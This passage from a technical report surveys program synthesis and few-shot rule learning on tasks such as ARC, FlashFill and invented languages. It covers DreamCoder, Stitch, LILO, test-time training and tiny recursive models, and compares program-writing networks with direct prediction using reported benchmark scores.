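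In the abstraction phase, the system looks for code that several solutions share and turns it into a new library function. A new function has a cost, because the library gets longer, but each solution that uses it gets shorter. DreamCoder adds functions for as long as they reduce this total:

```
length of the library  +  length of all solutions, rewritten to use the library
```

This again applies the description-length principle to a whole collection of tasks. The code that solutions share may not be visible at first. One solution might double every number in a list while another subtracts one from every number, each with its own recursive code. DreamCoder has to rewrite both before the common part appears, which is "apply some function to every element", an operation programmers call `map`. This example has about 10^14 possible rewritings. DreamCoder stores their shared parts only once,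 much as FlashFill does, so it can represent them in a structure of about a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute.

In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the network that guides the search. A hundred tasks are too few for this, so it combines the solutions from the waking phase with an equal amount of made-up data. To create a new task, the system assembles a random program from its library and runs it on inputs from the training tasks. It then searches for the most probable program that solves the new task, and trains the network to predict that program. As the library improves, the random programs become more like real solutions, which makes them better training data.

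DreamCoder limits the combinatorial explosion by using its library to shorten programs and its network to narrow the choices at each step. If 20 new library functions shorten a program from eight steps to three, the number of candidates falls from 34^8 to 54^3, or about 157,000. If the network instead narrows each of the eight steps to five likely operations, 5^8 candidates remain, or about 390,000.

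### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains: list processing, text editing, drawing with a simulated pen, building towers from blocks, describing patterns in text, fitting curves, physical laws and basic recursive functions. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. The best competition entry had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. With the same resources, DreamCoder solved 84.3%. It used a single learned library for all 108 problems, whereas the competition supplied a different hand-made set of operations for each one.

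In the list-processing experiments, DreamCoder built new functions from ones it had already learned. It first learned to filter a list, then used that function to find the largest element, and used that one to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list with five function calls, by getting the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. Using the functions it had learned, DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes.

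To separate the effects of the library and the network, the researchers tested versions that lacked one or the other. The full system solved the most test tasks in every domain where they made this comparison. Its advantage was clearest in drawing and tower building, where it solved nearly all the tasks and no alternative solved more than 60%. Across training cycles, deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, were associated with higher scores (a correlation of 0.79). This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison with reduced versions, because library depth and scores both tend to increase as training continues.

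These results are few-shot only in a limited sense. DreamCoder received 15 examples for each new list task, and as few as five examples or a single image for other tasks, but it had already practised on many similar tasks. In list processing, drawing and tower building, it practised on half of a collection of tasks and was tested on the other half. By Chollet's measure, that practice counts as experience and should reduce the credit for each new solution.

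Training DreamCoder also took a lot of computation, typically about a day on 20 to 100 processors for one domain. When it started with little more than basic list operations and recursion, it took five days on 64 processors, nearly a year of processor time, to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. In the process it rediscovered standard functions such as `map`.

Like DreamCoder, TransCoder makes up its own training tasks. Bednarek and Krawiec developed it for ARC, and it makes the tasks from its failures. A program that gives the wrong grids for one puzzle is still the right answer to a puzzle with those grids as its outputs. TransCoder created tens of thousands of practice tasks this way.

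### Stitch and LILO: cheaper libraries

DreamCoder's abstraction phase becomes impractical when the solutions are long, because the number of possible rewritings grows so quickly. Stitch, a tool by Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, avoids the rewriting and constructs the shared function directly. Here are three expressions from their programs, before and after Stitch adds f(a, b) = 3 + a × b:

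```
3 + (2 + 4) × 2          f(2 + 4, 2)
3 + 4 × (3 + x)          f(4, 3 + x)
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))    2 × f(x, 2 + 1)
```

Stitch builds the function from the outside in, leaving holes for the parts it hasn't chosen yet. The partial function "3 + hole" matches four places in these expressions, including the 3 + x inside the second one. Filling the hole with a product leaves three matches. Filling a hole can remove matches but never add any, so the total size of the matching code sets an upper limit on how much any completed version could save. If this limit is below the saving from the best function found so far, Stitch drops the partial function and all its completions.

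This made Stitch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method. It also used about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compressed the programs at least comparably well. It processed collections of a few hundred long programs in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's method couldn't handle even the simplest of them. But Stitch compares how programs are written and ignores what they compute so, as *AbstractBeam* (2024) points out, it can miss that x + 1 and 1 + x are the same function.

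Cheaper compression still leaves the problem of finding the first solutions. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, observe that DreamCoder spends much of its search time discovering basic functions that most programmers already know. Their system, LILO, gets a head start from a language model and repeats these steps:

1. The language model receives the current library, some solved tasks and a description of the new task in English. It proposes programs, and the system runs them to see which ones work.
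2. A guided search like DreamCoder's looks for further solutions.
3. Stitch compresses all the solutions into a new library, starting again from the original language each time so that poor early choices don't persist.
4. The language model gives each new function a name and a short description.

Names help the search as well as human readers. Stitch produces labels such as `fn_42`, and the language model solved fewer tasks when it had to use functions with such labels. In a text-editing domain, `fn_42` matched any vowel, so LILO renamed it `vowel_regex`. Finding this function by blind search would require considering 26^5, or about 12 million, combinations of five letters. LILO later used it to define consonants.

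LILO solved more tasks in text editing, graphics and questions about simple scenes than a version of DreamCoder that also used language. The comparison was fair, but the English descriptions make the problem easier than learning a rule from examples alone. The language model was also trained on a great deal of human code, so some of the library came indirectly from human programmers.

### What remains costly

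Library learning reduces the work of designing a language, but someone still has to choose the starting operations. Gulwani studied help forums extensively before designing FlashFill's language, yet it still couldn't turn a date into a day of the week. DreamCoder used a year of processor time on introductory exercises, which is a good reason not to start with almost nothing. Ellis and colleagues drew the same conclusion and suggested that future systems might start with the standard libraries of modern programming languages.

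Long programs are still hard for these methods. Even with execution guidance, Zohar and Wolf's system failed on about 40% of the 14-line problems, and 14 lines is short for ordinary software. A better library helps only if the new task can reuse functions from earlier tasks. Language models have since made it practical to generate much longer programs, largely because they learn from code people have already written.

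Noisy examples cause a different kind of failure, because a search that requires a perfect fit will reject the correct program if a single example contains a mistake. If each example has a 5% chance of being wrong, a set of ten has a 60% chance of being correct. FlashFill can sometimes spot the error. When a user typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones, it found a program that fit the other rows, flagged the odd one and suggested the correct spelling. This works when one bad example stands out from several good ones, but with only two or three examples there may be no way to tell which is wrong. A search can also accept programs that miss an example or two, but then more wrong programs pass. In the DreamCoder paper, Ellis and colleagues call noise and uncertainty a key challenge and recommend relying more on probabilistic and neural methods to handle them.

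## How do neural networks learn a new rule from a few examples?

A neural network can learn a new rule without searching for a program, by taking the examples as input, adjusting its weights to fit them, or both.

### Examples in the prompt

The simplest method is in-context learning, in which a language model gets the examples in its prompt and no weights change. The model samples its answer *y* from the distribution

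```
P( y | x1, y1, x2, y2, ..., xk, yk, new x )
```

so the examples affect only this one answer.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, measured how much giving a model examples helps on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 27 kinds of reasoning problem, mostly in ordinary language. A model with eight billion weights scored 40.9% with no examples and 50.5% with ten. ARC puzzles were harder for this method. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21%. OpenAI's o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, reached 82.8%.

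### Training a network to learn

Meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks, can make it better at in-context learning. The best-known test of this idea addresses a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that ordinary neural networks are not guaranteed to be able to recombine familiar parts, as people do when they learn "skip" and immediately understand "skip backwards".

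Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used invented languages whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. In one of them, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, and three other words act as functions:

```
dax fep            red red red          (repeat three times)
wif blicket dax    green red green      (alternate)
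dax kiki lug       blue red             (swap the two sides)
```

A learner who has understood these can work out "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The words before "kiki" give green red green and the word after it gives blue, so the answer is blue green red green.

Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such languages, each with randomly generated rules. For each language, the network received up to 14 example sentences and had to translate new ones. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on a language it had never trained on. It gave the right answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 people on the same task. The scores are close partly because the training data deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the rate people make them. When the researchers took the network's most probable answer instead of a random sample,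 the best training run got every question right.

The method also worked on SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one test, the network sees a single example of "jump" and must then translate combinations such as "jump around right twice". The meta-trained transformer got 0.22% of these wrong, compared with 99.27% for an ordinary transformer. But the meta-trained network failed every question that required outputs longer than those in training, and every question on three new kinds of sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works only when the new task as a whole resembles the training tasks.

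Later tests found failures even within that limit. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the transformer, which scored 95.2% on Lake and Baroni's validation questions. But only one of the 200 validation languages contained a form of rule absent from training, and most questions were short. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word inputs to 64.5% on eight-word inputs, the longest in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word inputs.

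The most telling failure involved two functions, one that swaps its two sides and one that keeps them in order. Willkomm and colleagues demonstrated both, alone and in combination, and then asked for a chain of swap, keep, swap. In one version of the test, the network got none of these chains right and mostly gave the answer for three swaps in a row. Yet when asked for the inner and outer parts separately, it got both right 98.8% of the time. A program can't fail in this way, because an interpreter passes the result of one function to the next. The result is evidence against the network having learned the rules, but nobody has yet tested people on these chains, so we don't know how they would compare.

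*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already raised similar doubts. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends Lake and Baroni's method to grid puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues report that the network's accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21% when demonstrated two-step combinations were removed from its training. Meta-learning therefore seems to teach a network the kinds of combination it practises, but much less about combining in general.

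### Test-time training, step by step

The test-time training procedure that Akyürek and colleagues used for ARC has six steps:

1. **Prepare the model.** They fine-tuned a Llama language model on artificial puzzles. Some came from Re-ARC, a set of programs that generate new grid pairs for the 400 public training tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote another 6,426 puzzle generators.
2. **Turn the demonstrations into practice tasks.** If a puzzle has pairs A, B and C, one practice task shows A and B and asks for the output of C. Others hold back A or B.
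3. **Make variants.** The software rotates, flips and recolours the grids and shuffles the order of the pairs, up to 250 practice tasks per puzzle.
4. **Fine-tune briefly.** The model goes through the practice tasks twice. Only a small set of added weights changes, called a LoRA adapter, and each puzzle gets its own.
5. **Predict.** The model answers several transformed versions of the real question.
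6. **Undo and vote.** The software reverses each transformation, keeps the three most common answers for each kind of transformation, and submits the two most common overall.

In the recolour-and-shift puzzle, rotating the grids a quarter turn clockwise changes the shift from right to down, and swapping green and yellow changes the new colour from green to yellow. The practice tasks therefore cover a family of related rules. If the model answers the rotated question correctly, rotating its answer back solves the original.

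To see which parts mattered, Akyürek and colleagues removed them one at a time from a version with one billion weights, using 80 evaluation tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without rotated, flipped and recoloured variants | 13 |
| Training on single pairs, with no other pairs as context | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
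| No training on the outputs of the demonstrations | 26 |

The variants made the largest difference. Without them, a puzzle with three pairs gives only six distinct practice tasks (three choices of the missing pair, times two orders for the others). The second-largest drop shows that test-time training works best when it improves in-context learning instead of replacing it. The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate on these 80 tasks, so the absolute scores may be slightly too high. Unexpectedly, the model did better after test-time training when its preparation left out the puzzles that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written.

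On the full public evaluation set, test-time training raised the score of a model with eight billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1%. It raised the score of Li and colleagues' output-predicting network to 53.0%. Before test-time training, that network solved 42.2% of the puzzles that their program-writing model could solve, and afterward it solved 73.5% of them. Direct prediction could therefore solve many of the puzzles that had seemed to require programs. Combining both kinds of model gave 61.9%, about the level of an average person, but only 47.5% on ARC Prize's hidden tasks.

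Test-time training helps with some types of problem more than others. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 7.3 points higher than in-context learning overall, but accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the method helps less when a task requires explicit step-by-step computation. *ARC Prize 2024* gives a possible reason, describing test-time training as a shallow recombination of functions already in the pretrained weights. The method still produced the top contest scores in both 2024 and 2025.

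### Small networks trained from scratch

These systems start from a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Since 2025, several researchers have skipped that step and trained small networks on little besides ARC puzzles.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights, attracted wide attention in June 2025. Its developers, Guan Wang and colleagues, reported a score of 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They attributed this result to the model's design, which is loosely based on the brain and combines a slow planning module with a fast module that handles details. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the model worked, with scores of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, but found that the design contributed little to its performance. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about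 five points of HRM.

Most of the gains came from an outer loop that feeds the network's answer back in for revision. Training with one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered more in training than in use, since a network trained with many revisions did well even with a single pass.

HRM receives an input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle variant, but never the demonstrations as context. Each variant has its own code, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The network therefore has to store the rule in its weights and the code, and it can't attempt a puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's demonstrations. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the 560 other puzzles in the original training set, it still scored 31%. So most of what it learned about a rule came from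 that rule's own demonstrations.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reduced the design to a single two-layer network with seven million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model or TRM. It keeps the input *x*, a current answer *y* and a working memory *z*:

```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = network(x, y, z)     update the working memory
        y = network(y, z)            revise the answer
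```

Each of the 16 rounds passes the data through 42 layers, so the tiny network acts like one with 672 layers. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct grid after every round, so the network learns to improve its current answer. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while a network with 27 million weights that predicted the grid directly scored 21.0% and 0%. On very hard Sudokus, a version of TRM trained on 1,000 puzzles solved 87.4% of new ones, and doubling the number of layers reduced this to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small networks with many repetitions overfit less, but says she has no theory to support this.

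Vakde objects that the "seven million" figure leaves out more than 100 million trained weights in the identifying codes, which make the model more like a lookup table. The codes are essential. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), accuracy fell to zero when a puzzle's code was blank or wrong. The same analysis found that voting over 1,000 variants added 10.75 points to the accuracy of the first answer.

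CompressARC goes furthest in using little data. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, start a new network with 76,000 weights for every puzzle and train it on that puzzle alone. The network turns random numbers *z* into a complete set of grids, including the missing output. Training minimises an estimate of how many bits it would take to reproduce the known grids:

```
bits to specify z  +  bits to correct the network's predicted colours
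```

Correcting a cell takes 0.15 bits if the network gives the right colour a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The network can lower the total by finding regularities that the pairs share. The missing grid adds no bits to the total, so the network fills it in according to those regularities. This is the description-length principle again, but the network gradually adjusts weights instead of searching through programs. It is only an approximation, because the formula doesn't include the length of the weights.

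CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. A standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. The difference comes from CompressARC's careful design. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating, flipping or recolouring a puzzle changes its answer in the same way, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. They used the training puzzles to guide these choices. Like a well-chosen DSL, this design gives CompressARC a good deal of built-in knowledge, even though it has almost no experience.

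### The successors of 2026

Much of the later work simplifies these networks or makes them cheaper. Vakde's transformer, which has no recursion, matched TRM for 67 cents, including training. This is good evidence that such scores don't require recursion. Removing either the transformer's codes for individual puzzles or its way of representing grid positions cut the score from 44% to 24%. *arc tiny transformer models*, a set of published models, includes a transformer with 50 million weights that scored 9% after pretraining on three billion tokens. Test-time training raised this to 47.75%, and pooling three separately adapted copies gave 51.5%.

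| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 41% | 5% | $1.48 per task in ARC Prize's check |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | About three days on four H100 processors |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | About 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | 67 cents for training and all ARC-AGI-1 answers |
| 50-million-weight transformer | 47.75% | – | Three billion tokens of pretraining, plus test-time training |

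The lowest price per task is $0.0007, for BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million weights from the company Pathway that scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The figure comes from Generative AI's newsletter *reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, which relied on the company's own material. Such prices usually exclude the cost of earlier training, but Vakde's total includes it.

Other successors change how the networks train or how they repeat their steps. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several, including the Simple Recursive Model, which drops TRM's separate answer state, and Equilibrium Reasoners, which train a network to settle on a solution and stay there. Other models treat the grids as pictures. VARC, an image-processing transformer with 18 million weights, reached 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using 400,000 generated grid pairs. LoopViT applies the same layers repeatedly and scores slightly higher with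 fewer weights.

### How much data is that?

A puzzle with three demonstrations sounds like very little data, but these networks process each pair many times in many forms. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, count the total:

```
pairs presented  =  original pairs × variants × passes
```

Pretraining TRM on the public training puzzles uses 1,302 × 1,001 × 100, or about 130 million, pairs. Test-time training on one new puzzle adds 3 × 1,001 × 100, or about 300,000. VARC's standard setting uses far fewer, at 15,300 per puzzle. These quantities cause practical problems. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) calculated that TRM's full training takes about 750,000 steps, while the contest's time limit allowed only about 15,000, each on half as many examples. The remedy was to train the model in advance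 and only fine-tune it during the contest.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck then varied these amounts, training on each evaluation puzzle separately and leaving out VARC's generated pairs. More presentations at test time helped both models in every comparison, but using the larger amount took more than ten times as much computing. The best scores with and without pretraining were:

| | No pretraining | With pretraining |
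|---|---|---|
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Still, VARC solved 35.5% of the set, which is striking because its network started with random weights and learned only from the demonstrations of one puzzle at a time and their variants. CompressARC, TRM and Vakde's transformer solved only about 20% when trained on one puzzle at a time, but VARC's result shows that this isn't a general limit of the approach.

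The best argument for calling such networks few-shot learners is that a person supplied only about three examples of the new rule, and rotating them doesn't add another. Repeated passes take computing time but add no information about the rule. On this view, presenting three pairs 300,000 times is like a program search that runs thousands of candidates on the same three pairs, and nobody counts those runs as extra data.

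However, most of the systems need much more than the new puzzle. TRM lost nearly half its score without pretraining, and the language models of Akyürek and colleagues relied on thousands of puzzle generators as well as their original training. Chollet's measure would count all of this as experience. ARC Prize (2025) adds that a model can overfit even a hidden test if the test's puzzles are too similar to public ones the model has trained on. It is reasonable to count either the examples of the new rule alone or everything that prepared the learner for it. The second count is fairer for a comparison with programs, provided that it also includes the work of designing the DSL.

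The variants also depend on human knowledge, because someone has to know that a rotated or recoloured ARC puzzle is still a sensible puzzle before a network can train on it. Few other tasks have variants that are so easy to produce. BIG-Bench Hard had no equivalent, and test-time training helped much less there. A column of dates in a spreadsheet would also lack such variants, because reversing a date usually makes it invalid.

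## Which generalises better when both are trained on the same data?

The fairest way to compare program synthesis with direct prediction is to train two similar networks on the same tasks, one to write a program and the other to predict the answer. Four studies have done roughly this.

Even these comparisons aren't perfectly equal, because the program-writing network is trained on the correct program for each task, while the predicting network is given only the outputs. Those programs were available because the training tasks were generated from them. For most real problems, nobody has a large supply of tasks with known programs.

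### Text editing: one program or six separate answers

Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, built both kinds of network for FlashFill's task in Excel. In one example, the user has typed "jan" next to January, "feb" next to February and "mar" next to March, and the system has to fill in the abbreviations for April and May. One network writes a program in a DSL, here "take the first three characters and put them in lower case". The other predicts the output directly, writing "apr" one character at a time. They call direct prediction "program induction", the reverse of how this report uses "induction".

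The two networks had nearly the same design and trained on the same artificial data, generated from random programs of up to ten expressions. They were then tested on 205 real Excel tasks, each with four examples to learn from and six cells to fill in. A task counted as solved only if all six cells were right. The network that wrote programs solved 81% of the tasks, and the one that predicted the cell contents solved 53%.

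Most of this gap came from checking programs against the examples. The program-writer produced 100 candidate programs, ran them on the four examples, and kept the most probable one that reproduced them all. With only one program, it did about as well as the predictor. Even a stronger version of the network, limited to one program, fitted the examples only about half the time. The predictor gained nothing from generating more answers, because it could not test which answer for April was right.

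The gap also depends on the scoring rule. When Devlin and colleagues gave credit for each correct cell, the program-writer's lead shrank from 28 points to 10. Its program usually got all six cells right or none, and fewer than 10% of its tasks were partly right, compared with 33% for the predictor. The predictor works out each cell separately, so it can get one unusual cell wrong and still get the others right.

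Predicting each cell separately becomes a disadvantage in a long column. If a predictor gets each cell right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it fills six cells without a mistake 74% of the time, but a hundred cells less than 1% of the time. A correct program fills a column of any length without a mistake. Devlin and colleagues therefore thought that all-or-nothing scoring suits a tool that fills a whole column, while scoring each cell separately suits one that suggests values as the user types.

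Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, giving OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini one example per task. For the program column below, the model wrote 32 programs and the researchers picked one at random from those that fitted the example.

| | Programs | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing: single outputs right | 79.9% | 87.4% |
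| Text editing: all four outputs right | 66.6% | 72.3% |
| Python exercises: single outputs right | 88.2% | 75.0% |
| Python exercises: all ten outputs right | 70.6% | 35.6% |

Direct prediction did better on text editing, where Lee and colleagues think general knowledge and pattern recognition help. Programs did better on the Python exercises, which need more computation and also came with an English description. The researchers then combined the methods. When the candidate programs disagreed about an output, the model chose the most plausible output, and the system discarded every program that had produced a different one. This solved 93.3% of the text tasks and 73.2% of the exercises, but the figures cover only tasks for which the model had written both correct and incorrect programs, so a correct program was always among the candidates.

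### Typing mistakes in the examples

Devlin and colleagues also tested examples with mistakes, which they made by inserting, deleting and replacing random characters. On clean examples, Excel's FlashFill scored 92%, the same as their best system, though Microsoft had developed FlashFill on these tasks. When the examples contained mistakes, FlashFill's score fell to 6%, while the program-writing network still scored 80%.

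This result favours neural networks over exact search, but not prediction over programs, because the network that writes programs and the network that predicts outputs directly each lost about two points for every wrong character. To make the program-writing network tolerate typing mistakes, the researchers trained it on examples that contained them and had it select the program whose outputs were closest to the examples, instead of requiring an exact match.

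A synthesiser can do something similar without a network. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes methods for finding the program that disagrees with the examples least often. Some of these methods have a proven limit on their error rate when the noise is limited, a guarantee that purely neural synthesisers don't offer.

### Writing the rules of a small language

The test tasks in *RobustFill* were new, but they needed the same kinds of operation as the training tasks. Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, went further and tested their networks on problems with more rules than any in training. They used invented languages like the one in which "dax" means red and "kiki" swaps its two sides. Their system writes such a language as an ordered list of replacement rules:

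```
dax            →  red
wif            →  green
lug            →  blue
x1 kiki x2     →  [x2] [x1]
u1 fep         →  [u1] [u1] [u1]
u1 blicket u2  →  [u1] [u2] [u1]
```

Here *u* stands for a single word and *x* for any sequence of words. An interpreter applies the first rule that matches the whole input, then does the same to the contents of each bracket. For "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the "kiki" rule gives [lug] [wif blicket dax]. The first bracket becomes blue and the second becomes green red green.

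The network reads the example sentences and proposes complete lists of rules. The system tries each list on the examples until one fits or 30 seconds have passed, which allows about a thousand attempts. For comparison, Nye and colleagues trained an earlier meta-learning network on languages from the same generator, but had it predict the answers directly. The training languages had two to four function words such as "kiki". The test languages in this table had many more:

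| Function words | Rules, with search | Rules, first attempt only | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96.0% | 59.5% | 58.5% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 56.0% | 62.5% |
| 13 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% |

The network's first list of rules was no better than a direct prediction. As in *RobustFill*, program synthesis did better than direct prediction only when the system could test its programs and try again. With this search, its accuracy also held steady as the answers got longer, while the accuracy of direct prediction fell.

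The full system scored 98.75%, above the human average, on a language that people had learned from 14 examples in an earlier experiment. The predictor scored 25%.

On the SCAN commands, the rule-writer answered every question correctly in all four tests, including one in which the answers were longer than any in the training set. The predictor got less than 1% right, partly because Nye and colleagues trained it on a wide range of grammars, which is harder but lets one network attempt all four tests. In earlier work, the same predictor was trained on tasks that kept SCAN's grammar and changed only which action each word stood for. It then scored 99.95% on the "jump" test, but only 16.64% on the test with longer answers.

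The rule-writer's perfect scores also depended partly on help from the researchers, who had written the generator of training grammars so that it could produce SCAN's grammar. They selected the examples in ways that suited the network, for instance by including more sentences with "around" and "opposite". If no list of rules fitted the first 100 examples, the system drew another 100 and tried again. With a single set of 100, accuracy was only 43.3% on the "jump" test, though it stayed above 98% on the other three tests.

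Nye and colleagues last tested the networks on number words from real languages, such as the Japanese for 4,500. They gave the networks the basic number words and 30 longer examples in each language. The rule-writer reached 100% in five of the nine languages and did worst in Vietnamese, with 69.5%. The predictor scored between 36.6% and 89.0%. The researchers had modelled the training rules on English, Spanish and Chinese, so the results for Japanese and Korean are more impressive than those for English.

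Writing programs doesn't guarantee success on such problems. Nye and colleagues rebuilt *RobustFill*, a network that writes programs, and it got only 3% to 4% right on the invented languages. *RobustFill* processes each example separately and merges the results only at the end, but in these problems one example explains "fep" and another explains "kiki". A network's design can matter as much as whether it writes programs or predicts answers directly.

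### Same puzzles, different successes

In both domains, a compact language could express nearly every rule. ARC's rules are harder to express this way, and the two approaches performed almost equally well on it.

Li and colleagues made the training puzzles for their two networks, both copies of Llama 3.1 8B, from Python solutions to between 100 and 160 ARC training tasks. They expanded these automatically into many thousands of new puzzles, each with its own program. Adding more hand-made solutions soon stopped helping, but more computing kept raising the scores, in training as well as at test time. The test was the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1:

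| Version | Programs | Direct prediction | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of training puzzles | 11.07% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Better training puzzles | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.5% |
| Largest versions | 38% | 43% | 56.75% |

The average person solves 60.2% of these tasks. The first two rows are the cleaner comparison, and each method scores higher in one of them, so neither has a clear advantage in overall score.

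In the first row, the separate scores add up to 24.6%, but the combination reached 19.5%, so at most about 5% of the tasks, or 20 puzzles, were solved by both models. Each model therefore failed to solve more than half of the puzzles that the other solved. This division was stable when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds.

On ConceptARC, a set of puzzles sorted by concept, programs did better on exact calculation and on rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction did better on vaguer visual concepts. For example, a few lines of code can count the cells in a shape and draw a bar of that length. A program that removes stray dots from a damaged pattern is much harder to write because it needs an exact definition of "stray".

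The scoring probably helped direct prediction too. An ARC puzzle usually asks for a single output, so a program gets no extra credit for being able to produce others. Under the most similar scoring rule in *RobustFill*, the program-writing model led by 10 points instead of 28.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the division. An interpreter carries out each operation exactly, whereas a trained network usually approximates it, and small errors grow when operations follow one another or when inputs leave the range of the training data. In one demonstration, a network with twelve hidden units that was trained to trace a circle produced a polygon with twelve corners, and its radius was off by up to 0.08. The explanation fits the results on ARC, but it appeared two years after them, so they aren't an independent test of it. Exact execution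 also helps only if the program is the right one.

*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), which defends deep learning for ARC, makes a related argument against programs, that hand-written search methods cope poorly with the almost unlimited range of transformations and ways of framing a scene in visual puzzles. After test-time training, however, the predicting network could solve most of the puzzles that the program-writer solved, so some of its earlier failures were due to its training rather than to a limit of prediction itself.

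Competitors have responded by combining the two approaches. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, the best entries using either approach alone scored around 40% that year, and all the top scores came from combinations. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, still mixed code with other kinds of answer. *Tycho* (2026), an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games, can write a program that models the game but doesn't have to when direct reasoning is enough.

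### New combinations of known operations

Li and colleagues started from a language model with a long and largely unknown training history, so their experiment can't show how either method handles operations in truly new combinations. Ouellette designed his experiment to find out. His main system, GridCoder 2, uses a small transformer that he trained from scratch, and it searches for a program as follows:

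1. The network receives the input grids, the results of all instructions so far, and the target grids. It assigns a probability to each possible next instruction, and the search drops those below 1%.
2. The search adds each remaining instruction to the current program. It multiplies the probabilities of all the instructions in the new program and puts the program in a queue.
3. It takes the most probable program from the queue and runs its last instruction.
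4. If the result matches the targets, the search ends. Otherwise it returns to step 1 with the new result.

Suppose the network gives one first instruction a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. The search tries the first. If the best way to continue from there has a probability of 0.2, that longer program gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the search turns to the 0.3 alternative. This lets it recover from a wrong first step. A program can have up to 20 instructions and keep five values in memory, and when the memory is full, the next instruction has to delete something. If the queue runs out early, the search starts again with a higher probability for some randomly chosen instructions. Restarting this way solved three more puzzles.

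The 14 training tasks consisted of six single operations (two flips, three shifts and recolouring) and eight pairs of them. The seven test tasks used the same operations in new ways. Each method had three minutes per puzzle, about the average in the ARC competition. Besides GridCoder 2, Ouellette tested:

- the same network without search, which simply takes the most probable instruction at every step;
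- the original GridCoder, which searches but doesn't run unfinished programs;
- Omni-ARC, a test-time fine-tuning method that came second in the 2024 competition. It uses Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, which Ouellette trained from scratch for this test.

| New task | No search | Original GridCoder | GridCoder 2 | Test-time fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right, recolour green | 10% | 70% | 100% | 10% |
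| Flip left to right, shift right | 0% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shift diagonally up and right | 10% | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 40% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Flip left to right, shift right, flip top to bottom | 0% | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Recolour green, shift diagonally | 0% | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| Shift left | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Median overall score in five runs | 10% | 43% | 80% | 10% |

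The results hardly varied between runs. GridCoder 2 scored between 78.4% and 82.8%, and test-time fine-tuning between 9.8% and 12.3%.

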